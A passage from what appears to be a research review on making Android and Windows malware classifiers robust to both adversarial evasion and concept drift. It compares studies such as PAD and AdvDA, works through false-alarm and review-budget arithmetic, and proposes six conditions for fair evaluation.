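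PAD trains the classifier and the detector together. During training, an algorithm searches for altered malware that would evade both, and both then learn from what it finds. The detector is a convex function, so the feature vectors it accepts form one connected region. If the detector's curvature outweighs the classifier's, the search objective has only one peak, and the search is unlikely to miss the worst attack. Measurements on one of the two datasets showed that this condition did not hold in every direction, so the theoretical guarantee applies only approximately.

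Li, Cui and colleagues used a version of the Drebin data with 5,560 malicious and 42,333 benign apps, and the Malscan collection, with about 11,600 of each. The table shows the share of altered malware that each system stopped against two attackers, one that computed the changes and one that imitated benign apps. Both attackers knew about the whole system.

| System | Drebin, computed | Drebin, imitation | Malscan, computed | Malscan, imitation |
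| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| The same network with a convex detector added afterwards | 0% | 10% | 1% | 7% |
| Network trained on attacks, no detector | 70% | 71% | 47% | 52% |
| PAD | 89% | 74% | 83% | 54% |

The detector added afterwards stopped 97% of the computed attacks on Drebin when the attacker did not know about it, but it was useless against an informed attacker. PAD's detector was much more useful because it was trained against such attackers. However, it made little difference against imitation attacks, where nearly all of the improvement came from training the network on attacks.

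PAD also raised the false-positive rate from 0.45% to 2.4% on Drebin and from 2.7% to 8.6% on Malscan, before counting any "not sure" answers. At its threshold, the detector rejected 5% of the validation apps. Some of those were malware that the classifier had already caught, so fewer than 5% would reach analysts, but even 1% would exceed most review budgets.

Li, Cui and colleagues also turned the altered vectors into real apps. Of 100 Drebin apps, 89 could run on a test device. Between 65 and 68 still behaved like the originals after the attacks, compared with 80 in a check without an attack. PAD also stopped most of the computed attacks on these real apps, but was again weaker against imitation. None of these tests measures drift, because the data were split at random, which mixed old and new apps.

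### False alarms and the review budget

Suppose a million files arrive each day and 200 of them are adversarial. A monitor catches 80% of those and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. It correctly flags 160 files and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,800, or 9,998. Only 1.6% of its 10,158 flags are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = π · d / (π · d + (1 − π) · f),

where π is the share of files that are adversarial, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Catching every adversarial file would add only 40 correct flags, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 wrong ones. For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.016%.

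Now suppose the operator also has a narrow attack detector that catches 60% of adversarial files and wrongly flags 0.01% of ordinary ones. The table compares four ways of using the two detectors, assuming that their detections and false alarms are independent and that analysts choose flags at random when they can't review them all.

| Rule | Right flags | False flags | Attacks found in 100 reviews | In 250 reviews | In 12,000 reviews |
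| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flag only if both agree | 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Narrow detector alone | 120 | 100 | 55 | 120 | 120 |
| General monitor alone | 160 | 9,998 | 2 | 4 | 160 |
| Flag if either one does | 184 | 10,097 | 2 | 4 | 184 |

The either-one rule catches the most attacks but is nearly useless to a team that can review only 250 files a day. That team should use the narrow detector alone, and a team that can review only 100 a day should review only the files that both detectors flag. Limits this low are realistic, since *Trident* describes expert labelling as costly and slow.

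The assumptions favour some rows over others. An unusual but harmless installer may look odd to both detectors, so requiring agreement would produce more than one false flag a day. With the general monitor, analysts who start with the highest scores would find more attacks than those who choose at random.

With a shared queue, the operator also has to decide how to order the flags. Suppose analysts can review 300 files a day. The narrow detector sends its usual 220 flags and a drift detector sends 80, so the analysts can review everything. Then a new Android version raises the drift flags to 5,000. If analysts draw at random from the queue, they will review about 13 of the narrow detector's flags and find seven attacks instead of 120. Reserving 220 reviews for the narrow detector's flags prevents this, and the other 80 reviews are probably enough to recognise a harmless update.

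Sorting the queue only by how likely each flag is to be right would cause the opposite problem. Attack flags would fill the queue, and the classifier would get few of the new labels it needs to keep up with drift.

### Attacks on ageing classifiers

The calculations above treat detection rates as fixed, but drift can change how well a classifier withstands attacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* measures this on KronoDroid, a collection of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. Its two parts contain 78,137 apps that ran on real devices and 63,991 that ran on an emulator. The study trains seven types of classifier on one year's apps and tests them on apps from later years, with and without an attack. The attacker can't inspect the classifier and practises on a simpler substitute.

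Adversarial accuracy measures robustness as the share of altered feature vectors that the classifier still labels correctly. It fell further below its same-year level as the gap between training and test data grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the drop ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and devices.

The study also retrained the classifiers on all the data available so far, or only on the last three years. These are the average results for real devices:

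| Features | Training data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Fall in adversarial accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions and intents | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 9.6 |
| Permissions and intents | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 1.4 |
| Permissions and intents | Last three years | 86.0% | 53.0% | 6.8 |
| System calls | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 16.9 |
| System calls | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 18.7 |
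| System calls | Last three years | 68.8% | 67.5% | 17.5 |

Retraining on all years repaired most of the loss for permissions and intents, but did not help with system calls.

Much of the fall in adversarial accuracy has little to do with the attack. With system calls, the attack reversed only 0.2% of the single-year classifiers' correct verdicts, yet adversarial accuracy fell by 16.9 points because those classifiers had become less accurate. With permissions and intents, the attack reversed many more verdicts, but its median success rate was about the same on later years as in the training year. Classifiers trained on the earliest years were the main exception. The study therefore gives good evidence that an aged classifier misses more altered malware, but weaker evidence that age makes it easier to fool on files it would otherwise classify correctly.

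Retraining may even make the attack more effective. On real devices, the attack reversed 18% of correct verdicts by classifiers that used permissions and intents and were trained on a single year of data. That share was 24% after training on all years and 28% after training on the last three years.

### Making a drift-adaptive detector robust

Li, Akil and Bertino start with AdvDA, a Windows malware detector designed to adapt to drift. It turns each program into an image and trains on older labelled files together with a few recent ones. A second network is trained to distinguish old files from recent ones by their embeddings, while the detector learns embeddings that make them hard to distinguish. What the detector learned from old malware should then also apply to new malware.

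The malware dated from March to December 2024, and 27% to 50% of the families in each month had not appeared the month before. Li, Akil and Bertino used the malware from March to May as the older data. For each month from July to November, they retrained the detector with 500 recent labelled files and tested it on the next month's malware.

They compared the original detector with eight hardened versions, using two attackers. One had full knowledge of the detector and altered its input directly. The other could only query the detector's score, and altered the program itself while keeping it working. The table gives averages over the five test months and three false-positive targets (0.5%, 1% and 2%), and includes only the stronger of two feature-level attacks.

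| Additional training | Feature-level attack succeeds | Program-level attack succeeds | Malware detected, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Feature-level attacks, old and recent files | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Program-level attacks, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Program-level attacks, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

A drift-adaptive detector can become robust to an attack it has trained on, but neither kind of training reliably protected it against the other attack. Training was also less effective against a stronger version of the same attack. A detector trained on the weaker version of the feature-level attack missed 3% of those attacks but 76% of the stronger ones.

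The attack figures count only malware that all nine versions detected before the attack, so the comparison leaves out the files closest to evading detection. The counted set was sometimes small, with only 54 files in one month at the strictest target. If an attack succeeds on 5 of 54 files, the true success rate could plausibly be from 4% to 20%.

Li, Akil and Bertino propose combining a detector hardened against feature-level attacks with one hardened against program-level attacks, and flagging a sample if either detector flags it. They warn that this could increase false positives. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate, the combined rate could reach 2%. A Bonferroni correction would keep the combined rate to at most 1% by setting each detector to 0.5%, but each would then catch less malware.

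Retraining on clean and adversarial files together may take fewer resources than building a combined monitor. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that adapting to drift and resisting attacks were largely separate problems over three years, but that this retraining helped with both.

### Six conditions for a fair test

These results suggest six conditions for a test of a combined monitor.

The data must be in time order, for the reasons TESSERACT established. This is difficult because malware creation dates are generally unknown, as Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out, so researchers have to use substitutes such as the date of first submission. Benign files need dates too, and those in Li, Akil and Bertino's study had none.

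A test of a combined monitor must use the same fixed threshold for drift and attacks. If the monitor has several scores, the whole decision rule must be fixed in advance, and every detector must run on every file. A study that tests the attack detector only on attacks and the drift detector only on drift misses the false flags that each detector would raise on the other's test files. Recalibration is fair if it uses only data that an operator would have had at the time.

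Researchers should test attacks on aged classifiers as well as fresh ones. They should also report how each classifier performs without an attack. Otherwise they may mistake ordinary decay for lost robustness, which is an easy mistake to make with KronoDroid's system calls.

Tests of a combined monitor must include an attacker who knows about it. In PAD's comparison, the same added detector stopped 97% of attacks when the attacker didn't know about it and none when the attacker did.

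Altered files must be working programs, because tests on feature vectors alone can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

Finally, the test must count false alarms as ordinary software drifts. If harmless drift raises every file's score, the detection rate will increase, but so will the number of false alarms, which makes the monitor less useful.

The table applies these conditions to the main malware studies. "No monitor" means that the study tested only the classifier.

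| Study | Time order | One threshold for both | Aged classifiers attacked | Attacker knows the monitor | Working programs | False alarms during drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grosse and colleagues (2017) | No | No | No | For the outlier class | No | No |
| Barbero and colleagues (2020) | Yes | No attacks | No attacks | No attacks | No attacks | Partly: all rejections counted together |
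| Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) | Yes, for drift | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Li, Cui and colleagues (2023) | No | No drift test | No | Yes | Yes, for some tests | No |
| Doan and colleagues (2024) | One ten-year gap | No | No | No | Yes, for some tests | No |
| *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) | Yes | No monitor | Yes | No monitor | No | No monitor |
| Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) | Malware only | No monitor | Only one month old | No monitor | One of two attacks | No monitor |

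None of these studies tests one fixed threshold on both problems, although each of the other five conditions is at least partly met somewhere in the table. EMBER2024 would suit a test that meets all six, because its benign files have dates too. Researchers could calibrate a monitor on the first weeks, freeze it, and count its flags every week after that. With 50,500 files a week, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would produce about 100 false flags, give or take 20, so a doubling would be obvious within a week. They could then attack the same classifier when it is new, six months old and a year old. To reliably tell a detection rate of 80% from one of 70%, they would need about 300 altered programs that still work at each age.
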